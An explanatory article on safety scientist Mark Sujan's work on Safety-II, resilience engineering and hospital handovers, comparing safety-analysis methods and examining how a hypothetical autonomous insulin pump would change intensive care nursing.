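# Mark Sujan on Safety-II, resilience engineering and the safety of AI in healthcare

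## Safety-II and everyday work in hospitals

Mark Sujan is a safety scientist who studies how hospital staff keep patients safe during everyday work, and how that work changes when a hospital introduces artificial intelligence. He is Professor of Safety Science at the University of York and a chartered ergonomist, a specialist in designing work and technology around people. He also teaches at the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, and chairs the AI and digital health group of the ergonomists' professional institute. HSSIB's page *Mark Sujan* listed these posts in December 2025.

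The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York marked Sujan's arrival with a *Spotlight profile* (2024), in which he said that safety problems with AI typically arise where the tool meets the clinical system around it, and that good machine learning practice alone cannot make the tool safe to use. He was applying an older way of thinking, much of it developed by others, that treats a hospital as a sociotechnical system in which people, tasks, technology, organisation and surroundings work as a whole.

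### Two meanings of safety

Hospitals usually judge their safety by counting adverse events, in which care harms a patient. The safety scientist Erik Hollnagel called this approach Safety-I. It treats safety as having few things go wrong, and its practitioners try to find and prevent failures, using tools such as incident reports, checklists and root cause analysis (tracing an accident back to its causes). Hollnagel's alternative, Safety-II, treats safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and its supporters study everyday work, which usually goes well. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) set out the move from one to the other in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for the Resilient Health Care Net, a network of clinicians and safety researchers. Some safety scientists object to the label Safety-I because it covers a great many different methods.

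*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022), which Sujan co-wrote, describes a paradox that gives a reason for a second definition of safety. The first definition treats safety as the absence of accidents, so anyone who uses it can study safety only by looking at occasions when it was missing.

Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, a field that dates roughly from an edited book of 2006 and studies how people and organisations cope with complexity and uncertainty. Resilience here means a system's ability to adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it keeps going in both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel's chapter on how to assess it, *Epilogue*, treats resilience as something a system does, which is why a tally of accidents cannot measure it. The chapter divides it into four abilities: monitoring,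 responding, anticipating and learning. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate these with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. Managers monitored admissions and staff sickness, and responded by changing rosters and moving non-urgent services into the community. They anticipated by forecasting how rising infections would affect capacity. Between waves, they could learn by asking what had worked last time and why.

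### An emergency department at work

The written workflow of an emergency department assumes that there is enough capacity for the patients who arrive. Verhagen and colleagues explain that this assumption fails because the number of ambulances varies, as does the supply of ward beds, diagnostic tests and community places for discharged patients. The department controls almost none of this. Its staff adapt by ordering tests early, switching to another patient while they wait for results, deciding who can safely wait, and putting patients in extra space such as an assessment unit.

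Resilience engineers call the written workflow work-as-imagined, meaning the work as procedures describe it or as managers and designers suppose people do it. Work-as-done is what staff actually do. The two may nearly match on a quiet morning but diverge on a bad evening. Performance variability is the difference in how people do the same task from one occasion to the next, and much of it comes from staff adapting to conditions.

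*Resilient Health Care as the basis for teaching patient safety* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) presents a teaching case about one adjustment to usual practice. A patient with kidney pain arrives on a winter afternoon when every cubicle is full, and the doctor suspects kidney stones. Usually, the doctor would order tests and an ultrasound, keep the patient until the results confirmed the diagnosis, and then refer the patient to urology. That could take a long time and would occupy a cubicle that a sicker patient may need. The doctor therefore considers how certain the diagnosis is and what the patient risks if it is wrong, and refers straight away. This frees a cubicle with little downside if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the patient may have to move again and urology will have spent effort on another team's patient.

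A doctor who refers a patient early does the same thing whether the referral frees a cubicle or is followed by harm. The core of the Safety-II view of variability is that success and failure come from the same adjustments, which people always make with incomplete information and limited time. This is also why its proponents distrust investigations that begin from harm. An investigator who sees only the bad outcome may well name the early referral as the cause and recommend a rule against it, without counting the times early referral freed a cubicle.

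A department can also fail even though no person or machine in it has failed. Verhagen and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, drawn from the safety researchers Woods and Branlat. In decompensation, demand rises until staff have no adjustments left to make, and a few more patients, whom they could easily have handled earlier, overwhelm the department. When groups work at cross-purposes, each does something sensible for itself, but their combined actions cause harm. Hollnagel calls the general process, in which everyday variations add up and amplify one another, functional resonance, and he devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to map it.

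### Trade-offs at the ambulance door

In *What keeps patients safe?*, Sujan (2016) examines what staff do when demands conflict, starting with handover, when one professional passes responsibility for a patient to another. Hospitals had mostly treated bad handover as a failure to transmit information and introduced standard scripts, but literature reviews found no reliable evidence that the scripts worked. Sujan thinks the underlying problem is that health services have finite resources and changing demands, so their priorities compete, and no procedure can settle in advance which should come first. Clinicians decide case by case, using their experience to weigh one risk against another. Sujan therefore considers performance variability an essential part of safe care.

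Sujan's example is a queue of ambulances outside an emergency department. A crew in the queue has to choose between staying with its patient and handing the patient to another crew so it can drive to the next emergency. Leaving lowers the risk that somebody in the community waits too long for an ambulance, but it raises the risk of a poor handover later, because the second crew knows the patient less well.

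The 2016 paper contains no new data. The evidence comes from *The Role of Dynamic Trade-Offs in Creating Safety* (Sujan, Spurgeon and Cooke, 2015), which reports fieldwork at three English hospitals and two ambulance services between April 2011 and December 2012. Researchers audio-recorded 270 handovers, all in the daytime, and two of the authors interviewed 39 staff for 20 to 50 minutes each. The team then took its preliminary findings to a workshop of twenty emergency care stakeholders from outside the study sites. The argument about trade-offs draws mainly on the interviews.

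The best thing in the fieldwork is a practice that staff called the "secret second handover", which the same three authors describe at length in a 2015 book chapter, *Translating Tensions into Safe Practices Through Dynamic Trade-offs*. One hospital, under pressure from national targets to get ambulances back on the road, had cut handover to a single conversation between the paramedic and the nurse coordinator. The paramedic was then supposed to take the patient to a cubicle and leave. In practice, paramedics often found reasons to linger over their paperwork, and the cubicle nurses went looking for them, so that the paramedic could repeat the handover to the nurse who would be looking after the patient.

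Everyone involved had a reason for what they did. The coordinator needed to know quickly how ill the patient was and where to put them, and saw the repeated handover as duplication that the hospital might be blamed for if ambulances ran late. The nurses said that small things never reached the notes. Paramedics had 15 minutes to hand over and another 15 to finish up, and one saw the half hour as theirs to use. They did not repeat the handover for every patient. One said, "When I am worried I will make sure that I'll talk to the nurse."

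Sujan and colleagues interpret this through activity theory, a school of psychology that grew out of the work of Lev Vygotsky, which Sujan first encountered through his doctoral supervisor. Activity theorists hold that contradictions within an activity drive its development and that nobody can permanently design them away. Managers introduced the single handover to save ambulance time, but it left paramedics with a worry they could no longer voice in the official slot. They made another slot, so some of the time saved was used up.

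Interviewees also described adjustments that went badly. Emergency doctors spoke of having to "sell" patients to specialist wards, and of specialties that had each drawn their "box" as small as possible. One consultant described how teams disagree over a patient bleeding from the gut, because it is unclear whether the bleed is in the upper or lower part and whether the patient belongs to surgery or general medicine. Meanwhile the patient waits in the emergency department "for hours and hours and hours". The ward turns patients away to protect scarce beds, while the emergency doctor pushes for admission to protect the patients still to come and to meet a four-hour waiting target. Sujan and colleagues treat this as working at cross-purposes, and it is a fair real-life example of harm that occurs even though no component has failed.

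The evidence shows convincingly that staff depart from procedure for considered reasons, and that managers may see a conversation as waste when frontline staff see it as protection. It cannot show that patients did better as a result. Nobody compared patients who got a second handover with patients who did not, and the interviewees were a convenience sample who gave favourable accounts of their own judgement. Sujan is therefore inferring the cause when he writes that patients mostly receive good care because clinicians adjust and make trade-offs. Procedures, training and equipment presumably deserve some of the credit too, and he grants that standardisation and checklists have their place.

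Sujan's recommendations are modest enough to remain reasonable despite the doubt. He recommends that investigators stop naming deviation from procedure as the root cause of an incident. He also wants hospitals to give staff paid time for improvement work and to support the informal groups, often meeting over lunch, in which people from different departments already sort out shared problems.

### What incident reports miss

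In *Learning from incidents in health care*, Sujan, Huang and Braithwaite (2016) applied the same ideas to incident reporting, the main way hospitals try to learn from experience. Some of their criticisms are practical and do not depend on theory. Staff fear blame, many doctors regard reporting as a job for nurses, and people who do report often hear nothing back. Hospitals receive too many reports to analyse them all in depth. Managers use the number of reports to track how often incidents happen, although research has found it to be a poor measure of this.

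The other complaints are about what investigations produce, even when they run well. A serious incident creates demand for a quick fix, which seldom involves questioning the assumptions behind the procedure. The organisational theorists Argyris and Schön called this single-loop learning; in double-loop learning, the organisation also examines the assumptions. The fix tends to be a new rule or extra check that pushes staff back towards work-as-imagined, even though the procedure may have been unworkable from the start. Staff then find a way round the new rule. If they have to hide the workaround, managers know even less about the real work than they did before the incident.

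The paper adds no new data and relies on earlier published research, some of it by Sujan and Braithwaite. Studies in healthcare directly support its practical complaints, but its models of organisational learning come largely from other industries, including oil, chemicals and energy. The authors also admit that they simplify when they describe incident reporting as pure Safety-I.

Sujan and colleagues want hospitals to learn from ordinary days instead of doing more reporting. One method is to collect accounts of "hassle", anything that causes clinicians problems in their daily work, such as missing equipment during a radiology procedure. Blame matters less because the accounts don't have to involve harm. They also usually describe how staff coped, which incident reports tend to leave out because by then the coping has failed. A second method, which Sujan and colleagues take from Chuang and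 Wears, adds to the conventional investigation. After a run of infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein), a hospital adopted a standard set of steps for the procedure and then studied how staff actually used them. It found several workarounds, for instance in where staff placed the line in certain patients, and reviewed them openly in meetings. Sujan and colleagues would also like procedures to give staff options and criteria for choosing between them.

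The second method is more persuasive, since a hospital doesn't have to give up anything to use it. Neither example includes figures for harm before and after, though, and the authors suspect that numerical measures of resilience "might remain elusive". A hospital that took their advice would have to rely on interviews and observation to tell whether it was working.

### Teaching the next generation

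The 2019 paper that includes the kidney case is mainly a critique of the World Health Organization's patient safety curriculum, in its 2011 edition for all health professions. Sujan and colleagues, including Hollnagel and Braithwaite, examined the text of the curriculum's eleven topics. They asked how it defines safety, how it teaches people to manage safety, what people are expected to learn from, and how it treats variability.

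They place the curriculum in Safety-I on all four points. It defines patient safety as reducing the risk of unnecessary harm to an acceptable minimum, and a violation as a "deliberate deviation from an operating procedure, standard or rule". The second definition troubles them more because, in their view, staff deviate every day and that is usually how the work gets done. They think only the topic on complexity comes close to Safety-II. It accepts that nobody can predict a health system's behaviour from knowledge of its parts, but then returns to a "systems approach to errors", which looks for hidden weaknesses that let a mistake through. Every topic opens with a story of something going wrong. The first is about Caroline Anderson, 37, who died of bacterial meningitis four weeks after giving birth, following incomplete records, a hurried diagnosis and poor infection control.

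The curriculum dates from 2011 and its critics devised the test it fails, so the result is not very surprising, but their reading of the text seems accurate. The Anderson case is a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge, because skipped infection control does not look like skilful adaptation. They also offer no reading of her death that would have taught students more than the original does. They do address the related worry that talk of adaptation excuses carelessness. They reply that staff mostly depart from protocols because they feel responsible for the patient, and that recklessness is "probably the exception". The handover interviews are consistent with that reply, but the interviewees were explaining their own behaviour to a researcher.

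They propose an additional topic that opens with stories in which nothing goes wrong. One is about the kidney patient. In the other, a technician warns the hospital pharmacy that the CT scanner is down and 37 patients are waiting, so a rush of prescriptions will follow once it is working again. The pharmacy decides to put urgent medicines and those for patients going home first, accepts delays to the rest, and calls a technician back from the wards. Students would learn to recognise such strategies in their own jobs and to see how an adjustment in one department can add to another's workload.

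The paper also suggests a bolder plan, a whole curriculum built on these principles. Adding the principles as a single topic would leave students with two conflicting accounts of what a deviation is, which the paper says might be useful to debate in class. It acknowledges that evidence for the approach in practice "is still developing", but recommends starting to teach it anyway, partly in the hope that wider use will supply the evidence.

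## The surgical ward study and criticisms of Safety-II

The case for Safety-II in emergency care came from interviews and teaching stories, without a conventional safety analysis of the same work for comparison. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, made that comparison for one problem, how hospital staff notice and treat a patient who gets worse after surgery. They represented Safety-II with FRAM and Safety-I with the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and asks how each could fail.

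Failure to rescue is the death of a patient who developed a complication from an operation. The rate is the share of patients with complications who die, and Sujan and colleagues cite a range of 8% to 18% across surgical settings. Some of that variation probably comes from differing definitions. According to a 2026 review, *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice*, researchers have used 131 different complications to define the rate across 295 studies. The measure is still useful because hospitals where more surgical patients die are worse at saving patients who have complications, though they do not necessarily have more complications.

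The study took place in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit at a National Health Service teaching hospital in England. About 35 staff worked there during the day, including four consultant surgeons. At night, medical cover fell to two junior doctors, two middle-grade doctors and one consultant.

### How SHERPA and FRAM work

SHERPA comes from the nuclear industry of the 1980s. The analyst first divides a goal into tasks and sub-tasks. On the ward, the goal was to manage a patient at risk of deterioration. It had eight parts, from watching for signs of distress to carrying out an escalation such as a transfer to intensive care. Which parts apply depends on the patient's trigger score, which reflects how abnormal the vital signs are.

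The analyst then asks people who know the work how each step might fail, prompting them with a standard list of errors in acting, checking, retrieving information, communicating and selecting. For example, a person might skip a check, do only part of it, do it too late or check the wrong thing. For each believable failure, the experts describe the consequences and the "performance influencing factors", which are conditions such as workload, inexperience or awkward equipment that affect how likely the failure is. They then suggest how to prevent the failure or limit the damage. The experts in this study were a nurse, a middle-grade doctor and a consultant surgeon from the unit, and an advanced clinical practitioner from outside the hospital.

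In FRAM, a function is a purposeful activity that a person, machine or organisation carries out. An analyst draws each function as a hexagon, with one corner for each of six aspects. The input starts the function, and the output is what it produces. A precondition must hold before the function can begin, a resource is something it needs while it runs, a control steers it, and time covers any schedule or deadline. Lines join the output of one function to the other aspects of the next, so the analyst can follow a late or poor output through the system.

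In the method's four steps, the analyst identifies the functions, describes how each one varies, traces how variation in one affects the others, and looks for ways to monitor and control the variation. Sujan and colleagues changed the second step a little. Hollnagel's original method describes variability by timing and precision, but they asked staff neutrally whether people always did a task the same way and, if not, why. They then linked the answers to the four resilience abilities and asked staff how the unit could strengthen those abilities. The data came from 31 interviews and two workshops with nurses, doctors, porters, managers and others. The 2024 paper gives the figure 14 for the workshops, presumably the number of participants.

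### Taking a patient's vital signs

Nurses on the unit are supposed to measure vital signs at set times. In the SHERPA analysis, this step can fail in two main ways. The nurse may take the measurements very late or not at all, because of a heavy workload, short staffing or missing equipment, or may misread them, because the equipment is hard to use or the procedure is unclear. Either failure delays escalation, which means calling in somebody more senior. The suggested remedies are enough staff, enough equipment, an up-to-date procedure and competent nurses.

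In the FRAM analysis, the same lateness needs explaining before anyone decides whether it is a failure. The nurse may not want to wake a sleeping patient, or another patient may seem to need the nurse more. The timing then affects later steps. Prompt measurements help staff escalate quickly, but colleagues may stop hurrying if a nurse often raises the alarm unnecessarily. A doctor with a bad feeling about a patient may also ask for more frequent measurements and for a call at a lower score than the protocol requires.

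The FRAM account is clearly better at explaining what nurses are doing. SHERPA includes workload only as a condition that makes failure more likely, and each step either fails or succeeds. A SHERPA task plan also can't easily show that staff sometimes rightly ignore a high score because it is normal for that patient. FRAM can show this, and it can include functions that staff invent as they go. For example, when a consultant postpones an operation until morning, when more colleagues will be around, somebody has to keep reassessing the patient overnight, and that reassessment becomes a new function in the model.

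FRAM also has drawbacks. An analyst can keep adding connected functions until the model becomes unmanageable, and many practitioners need special software to handle it. SHERPA needs only a drawing program and a spreadsheet, and it allows much closer study of a small task, such as operating a device.

### What the two methods recommended

The SHERPA participants asked for adequate staffing, less reliance on agency staff who did not know the unit, better-maintained procedures, and training in teamwork and communication. They also wanted patients to be able to raise concerns. Participants in the FRAM workshops had more ambitious ideas, including shared workspaces where staff could mention their worries, and plans made at admission that anticipate complications and involve other specialties. They also proposed forecasting demand to set staffing levels and using machine learning to predict which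 patients would deteriorate.

Sujan and colleagues think SHERPA's recommendations are easier to defend to funders, because each can be tied to a particular risk. But they doubt that these familiar recommendations will change the system much. FRAM's recommendations are broader, and a project team often has no authority to carry them out. A ward can arrange a training session by itself, but it can't easily redesign its building or make several departments plan together.

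The link between risks and remedies is weaker than this suggests, though, because several rows of the SHERPA analysis have no suggested improvement. These are mostly cases where the hospital has run out of something, such as intensive care beds, operating theatres or a junior doctor's time. The analysis even lists the lack of an intensive care bed under the error type "information not communicated", which describes a communication failure rather than a shortage. The authors do say that such failures are not necessarily human errors.

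It is hard to know how much of the contrast comes from the methods. The same researcher applied both, and Sujan and colleagues call the result a critical reflection rather than an independent evaluation. SHERPA drew on four people, while FRAM drew on 31 interviews plus the workshops. SHERPA analysts normally follow a "hierarchy of control", looking first for ways to rely less on people and only then for ways to make their jobs easier. The researcher left this out because the ward had few engineering controls to work with and experts dispute whether the hierarchy suits healthcare. This may partly explain why the SHERPA list relies so heavily on training and procedures. The FRAM participants suggested ways to strengthen resilience because the researcher asked them to.

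The study measured no patient outcomes, so it cannot show which list would save more lives. The authors do not claim that either method is superior or say when to choose one over the other. They add that much depends on the analyst. An analyst using SHERPA could trace an unclear procedure back to how the hospital writes its procedures, and one using FRAM could simply look for variable functions and try to constrain them.

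### Leveson's objection

SHERPA also fits awkwardly with Hollnagel's description of Safety-I as mainly reactive, because a SHERPA analyst looks for failures before they happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 40 years in safety engineering, thinks the whole description is wrong. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward".

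One of Leveson's examples is Hollnagel's claim that ordinary accident analysis and risk assessment assume that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. She replies that she has never met an engineer who believed this. Engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns", and if they had foreseen everything they would have no reason to assess risk. She also complains that Hollnagel gives almost no citations or examples, that he confuses workplace safety with the safety of engineered products and systems, and that after 200 pages of criticism he recommends keeping the old methods.

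Leveson's 2026 paper *Safety-III* extends the argument to healthcare. She points out that hospital staff sterilise equipment without waiting for an outbreak, so prevention can hardly have originated with Safety-II. She also thinks that "things that go right" is too vague to define safety. Something goes right when patients enjoy their meals, or when a chemical plant meets its daily quota while poisoning the surrounding land, but neither makes anyone safer.

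This is a good criticism of Hollnagel's wording, and it also applies to "the ability to succeed under varying conditions," which doesn't specify what counts as success. In the ward study, the researchers could say what success was only after they had chosen a harm to prevent, which was patients dying after complications.

Leveson's second worry is about learning from success. Operators used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how they worked, exposed a patient to a massive overdose. A long run without accidents can make people confident in an unsafe practice, and they may discover the limit of safe operation only by exceeding it. She says she cannot imagine why an accident investigator would spend time on how things usually go right.

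One of her own cases suggests a reason. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and this had never mattered, but this operation was a new type that required it. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual handover did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible for it. This explanation is convincing, and much of it describes how the work normally went, which Safety-II researchers would also have wanted to know. On this point the two sides seem closer than Leveson allows, provided that Safety-II researchers study ordinary work for its hidden dangers as well as its successes.

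Her third argument is the most useful for hospitals. She says resilience has to be designed into the whole system, because adaptable staff can do little without the means to adapt. They need a way to detect that something is wrong, accurate information in time to use it, and some action they can take. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement and left them without instruments or power. Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, begins with the losses people want to avoid. Engineers identify hazards, the states that can lead to those losses, and design the system to eliminate or control them. For example, a hospital could buy drug, oxygen and feeding tubes that physically cannot be connected to one another, instead of relying on a policy that tells staff to connect them correctly. Neither set of ward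 recommendations includes many design changes of this kind.

Sujan's work is not the direct target of Leveson's straw man charge. She relied only on Hollnagel's two books, partly because other supporters, particularly in healthcare, had put their own slant on his ideas. She also concedes that standard safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of failures that start from a root cause, which is one of the things Hollnagel objects to. She adds that hospitals are adopting failure modes and effects analysis, an older method for listing how components can fail, just as other industries abandon it. Hollnagel's description of safety engineering may therefore fit a fair amount of what hospital safety teams do, even if it is badly unfair to aircraft designers.

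Leveson can point to impressive results in aviation. She calls the early uses of Safety-III in healthcare "very promising", but many of the works she cites for this are student theses and workshop talks.

### What supporters of Safety-II concede

In their 2022 paper, Verhagen and colleagues, including Sujan, had already accepted that the label Safety-I is arguably an oversimplification. They were also unusually frank about practical problems.

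The main criticism of Safety-II is that its researchers have been better at describing work than at changing it. A FRAM study can show in detail how a task varies, but it offers little guidance on what to do next. In his book on FRAM, Hollnagel suggests that organisations "dampen" variability that is getting out of hand. Verhagen and colleagues note that he doesn't explain how to do this without going back to rules and barriers, which Safety-II was supposed to move beyond. They also found few studies in which anyone had developed a Safety-II intervention, tested it and shown that care improved.

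Part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as improvement. Verhagen and colleagues think it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by Safety-I's measure, the count of adverse events. They suggest using portfolios and reflection, as educators do to assess competence. These methods could show whether a hospital was getting better at learning, but for a problem like failure to rescue they would be a poor substitute for counting deaths, because the purpose of responding well is to keep the patient alive.

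They say the two approaches complement each other. Standard routines and checklists suit repetitive, predictable work, such as treating many similar cases in a specialist clinic. Teams treating patients with several interacting illnesses need more freedom, and extra barriers may make their work more complicated and less safe. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which approach suits work that falls between these two kinds. Taking vital signs, for example, is repetitive and follows a fixed schedule, but nurses also adjust it for good reasons.

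Like Sujan, Huang and Braithwaite, they advise hospitals to start by adding a study of everyday work to ordinary incident investigations. Hospitals can also use their regular meetings about deaths and complications to discuss patients who did well despite similar risks. Neither step requires studying everything that happens in the hospital.

The paper also offers "a first piece of evidence", which is weaker. Verhagen and colleagues reinterpret some well-known safety projects, including one in Michigan that reduced bloodstream infections from catheters. The project introduced a checklist and a supply cart, but local teams also had to adapt the checklist and redesign their daily work, so its success might be partly due to bringing work-as-imagined closer to work-as-done. But a supporter of checklists could just as easily credit the checklist, and we can't tell from the infection figures which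 explanation is right.

### Evidence that care improves

Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, searched for studies of practical Safety-II tools. They screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles describing 16 tools, five of which nobody had tested. They left out FRAM because other reviews cover it, and their search ended in February 2023. In most of the tests, researchers asked staff what they thought of a tool or whether it helped them understand everyday work. Staff generally liked the tools, but few studies looked at patients.

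The most studied tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report a colleague's good work much as they would report an incident. One children's intensive care unit used it to praise doctors and nurses for excellent prescribing or giving new antibiotics promptly, and its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. In an acute medical unit, staff picked a "save of the month" and discussed why the care had worked. Cardiac arrests there fell by more than half. The exact size of the fall is unclear because the review gives the earlier rate per hundred and the later one per thousand.

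These are encouraging results from single units. But the prescribing study is odd evidence for Safety-II, because staff were praised for meeting a "gold-standard" for prescribing. That looks like a friendlier way to get people to follow a standard, which is worthwhile but provides little evidence about whether adaptation makes care safer.

A Swedish neonatal unit tried something closer to the theory. Staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to talk about how they had succeeded that day. Most comparisons of safety culture before and after showed no difference, and staff found it hard to reflect on days when things had gone well. Many people didn't answer the survey, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea either.

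Sujan's more recent writing makes a more limited claim for Safety-II. In *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026) assess Hollnagel's influence on patient safety. They call the contrast with Safety-I "contested" and rhetorical, but credit it with helping practitioners and policymakers think differently. They see Hollnagel's lasting contribution as a "reframing" of patient safety rather than a fixed doctrine or a set of interventions. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that Safety-II makes patients safer. It also means the evidence has to come from the particular changes people make under the influence of Safety-II.

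The ward research has led to a large trial of such changes. The 2024 comparison was part of RESPOND, a programme to improve the response to patients who deteriorate after emergency surgery. The University of Oxford's *The RESPOND Programme* describes a progression from interviews to designing interventions, a small pilot and then a national randomised trial. The trial is planned for 24 hospital sites in England, according to TrialX's copy of its registry entry, *Rescue for Emergency Surgery Patients Observed to uNdergo Acute Deterioration*. The hospitals adopt the new system on different, randomly chosen dates, and the researchers compare each hospital's performance before and after. The investigators estimate that better rescue systems could prevent up to 3,000 deaths a year.

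The study is due to run until January 2027, according to *RESPOND study*, its entry in the public ISRCTN trial register. It could provide much better evidence than staff surveys or results from single wards. But the hospitals are testing a package of human factors changes, so even a clear fall in deaths would not show how much of the benefit came from Safety-II.

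## An autonomous infusion pump in intensive care

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Sujan led a project that used FRAM, SHERPA and a third method to analyse how a pump that set and changed the rate by itself would affect the work of an intensive care unit. The hospital had no such pump, so the team imagined one, whereas the researchers on the surgical ward analysed work that staff were already doing.

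The pump existed only as a scenario. It was still a distant prospect in 2023, when the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* reported that no healthcare system was making informed decisions autonomously in complex environments. In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) still knew of no smart pump with an AI algorithm, although researchers have developed automatic insulin delivery for people with diabetes. The project's findings are therefore predictions, and most of the evidence for them dates from 2018 and 2019.

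Early in the project, Sujan, White, Furniss and colleagues (2019) complained in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* that AI in use received too little independent evaluation. The project's University of York web page, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, describes a study of the clinical system rather than the technology. The setting was an intensive care unit in an English hospital, with 16 or 20 beds (the project's papers give different numbers).

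### One patient and three pumps

In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) describe a scenario in which a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes has sepsis following pneumonia and needs insulin through a pump. At the baseline level, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump, and changes the rate as blood sugar results come in.

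At the automated level, the pump checks the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe by barcode, then programs itself and starts without a final human confirmation. It alerts the nurse only if something in the records, such as a steroid prescription, suggests that the usual protocol may not work. The autonomous pump also chooses the protocol. It measures blood sugar continuously and, within preset limits, adjusts the insulin in advance as it learns how this patient responds.

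The team used the scenario in interviews with 26 people between May and November 2019: 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators and four patients who had been in intensive care. The interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes.

### What the three analyses found

The official process for giving a drug starts with a complete written prescription. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, explain why nurses often have to work without one. In an emergency, a doctor may give a verbal order while treating the patient and write it up afterwards. An infusion may be about to run out when no doctor is free to reorder it, so the nurse continues it and expects the order to follow. Sometimes the prescription says only "fluids". The nurse then considers how potent the drug is, how urgently the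 patient needs it and how hard the doctor will be to find, and either goes ahead with the infusion or challenges the doctor.

Even complete prescriptions can conflict. A very sick patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions, with few places to connect them and some drugs that can't share a line. Nurses sometimes give a quick, less important drug before a critical one so that the quick one isn't delayed too long. They may also use a connection site that shows early signs of infection, because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

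A designer who knew only the official process might build a pump that will not run without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this "could be disastrous in urgent cases".

The researchers deliberately left ordinary slips out of the FRAM analysis so that they could study variability without treating it as failure. The SHERPA analysis covered those slips, including putting a label on the wrong syringe. Automation could make this mistake harder to catch, since a pump that identifies drugs by barcode would presumably accept the label. The unit already bought insulin and some other high-risk drugs in ready-to-use form, which gives staff fewer chances to make the mistake.

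The third method, bow-tie analysis, was better suited to hazards that the new pump would create. The analyst draws a hazard in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and adds the barriers that could interrupt each path. One hazard was the pump acting outside clinical guidelines without the authority to do so. A hard limit on the dose could prevent this, and a nurse who noticed the strange rate could intervene afterwards. Studying nurses' existing work could not easily have revealed this hazard, because their pumps did not set doses automatically.

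These examples are a good argument for using more than one method, but the FRAM analysis relied on a small group. Everyone who wrote the paper also took part in the analysis, and the clinician most closely involved was one nurse. The team studied one unit and acknowledges that it could have consulted more people.

### What nurses learn by adjusting a pump

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Intensive care nurses get some of it from routine tasks. To adjust insulin, a nurse has to look at the blood sugar and think about why it has changed. A member of the hospital's education staff told Sujan and colleagues that there can be many reasons, including steroids, adrenaline, starting or stopping the patient's feeding, and drugs that come mixed in a sugar solution.

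Prescriptions also keep nurses informed. Furniss and colleagues write that, ideally, the nurse and doctor share an understanding of what is wrong with the patient and what may happen next. If an order doesn't fit that understanding, the nurse feels uneasy and questions it.

An autonomous pump would adjust the insulin itself, giving the nurse one less reason to think all this through. It might work well for days and then hand back control because the patient's blood sugar had stopped responding. The nurse would have to take over at the hardest moment, knowing less about the patient than if they had been adjusting the insulin all along. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this general problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

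The pump is supposed to save nurses time. One nurse doubted that it would save much, because nurses check the pumps while assessing the patient anyway. Automation would "only free up seconds", and nurses would lose a chance to look at the patient and talk to them.

The best evidence for this loss of awareness comes from aviation. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with different levels of automation. Their manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. How much trouble they had seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.

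This makes the worry about nurses plausible, but an intensive care nurse usually has only one patient and many other reasons to watch that patient closely. Nurses might keep more of their awareness than pilots do. The project had no pump to test this with. In his chapter of Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age* (2023), Sujan leaves open whether nurses would gain time with patients or spend that time supervising pumps away from the bedside. *Assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) still describes the move away from the bedside only as a possibility.

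The pump would need good information too. Sujan's chapter points out that electronic patient records are often incomplete, so staff might have to spend extra time filling them in for the pump. The FRAM findings suggest one reason this would be difficult. If a doctor orders a steroid verbally and writes it up later, the pump may adjust insulin without any record of the drug raising the patient's blood sugar.

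### Handing back control of blood sugar

Sujan's earlier research on ambulances treated handover as a negotiation between people with different needs. In their 2020 paper, Sujan and colleagues apply this idea to the pump, asking when it should hand over, to whom, with what information and by what means.

Suppose the pump is giving insulin but the patient's blood sugar isn't falling. The pump could raise the alarm once it has clearly failed to bring the level down, or earlier, when it predicts that it will fail. An early warning gives the nurse time to work out what is wrong, but it will probably also mean more false alarms. Intensive care already has too many. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study that counted 45.5 alarms per patient per hour and found that only about one in 13 infusion pump alarms was true.

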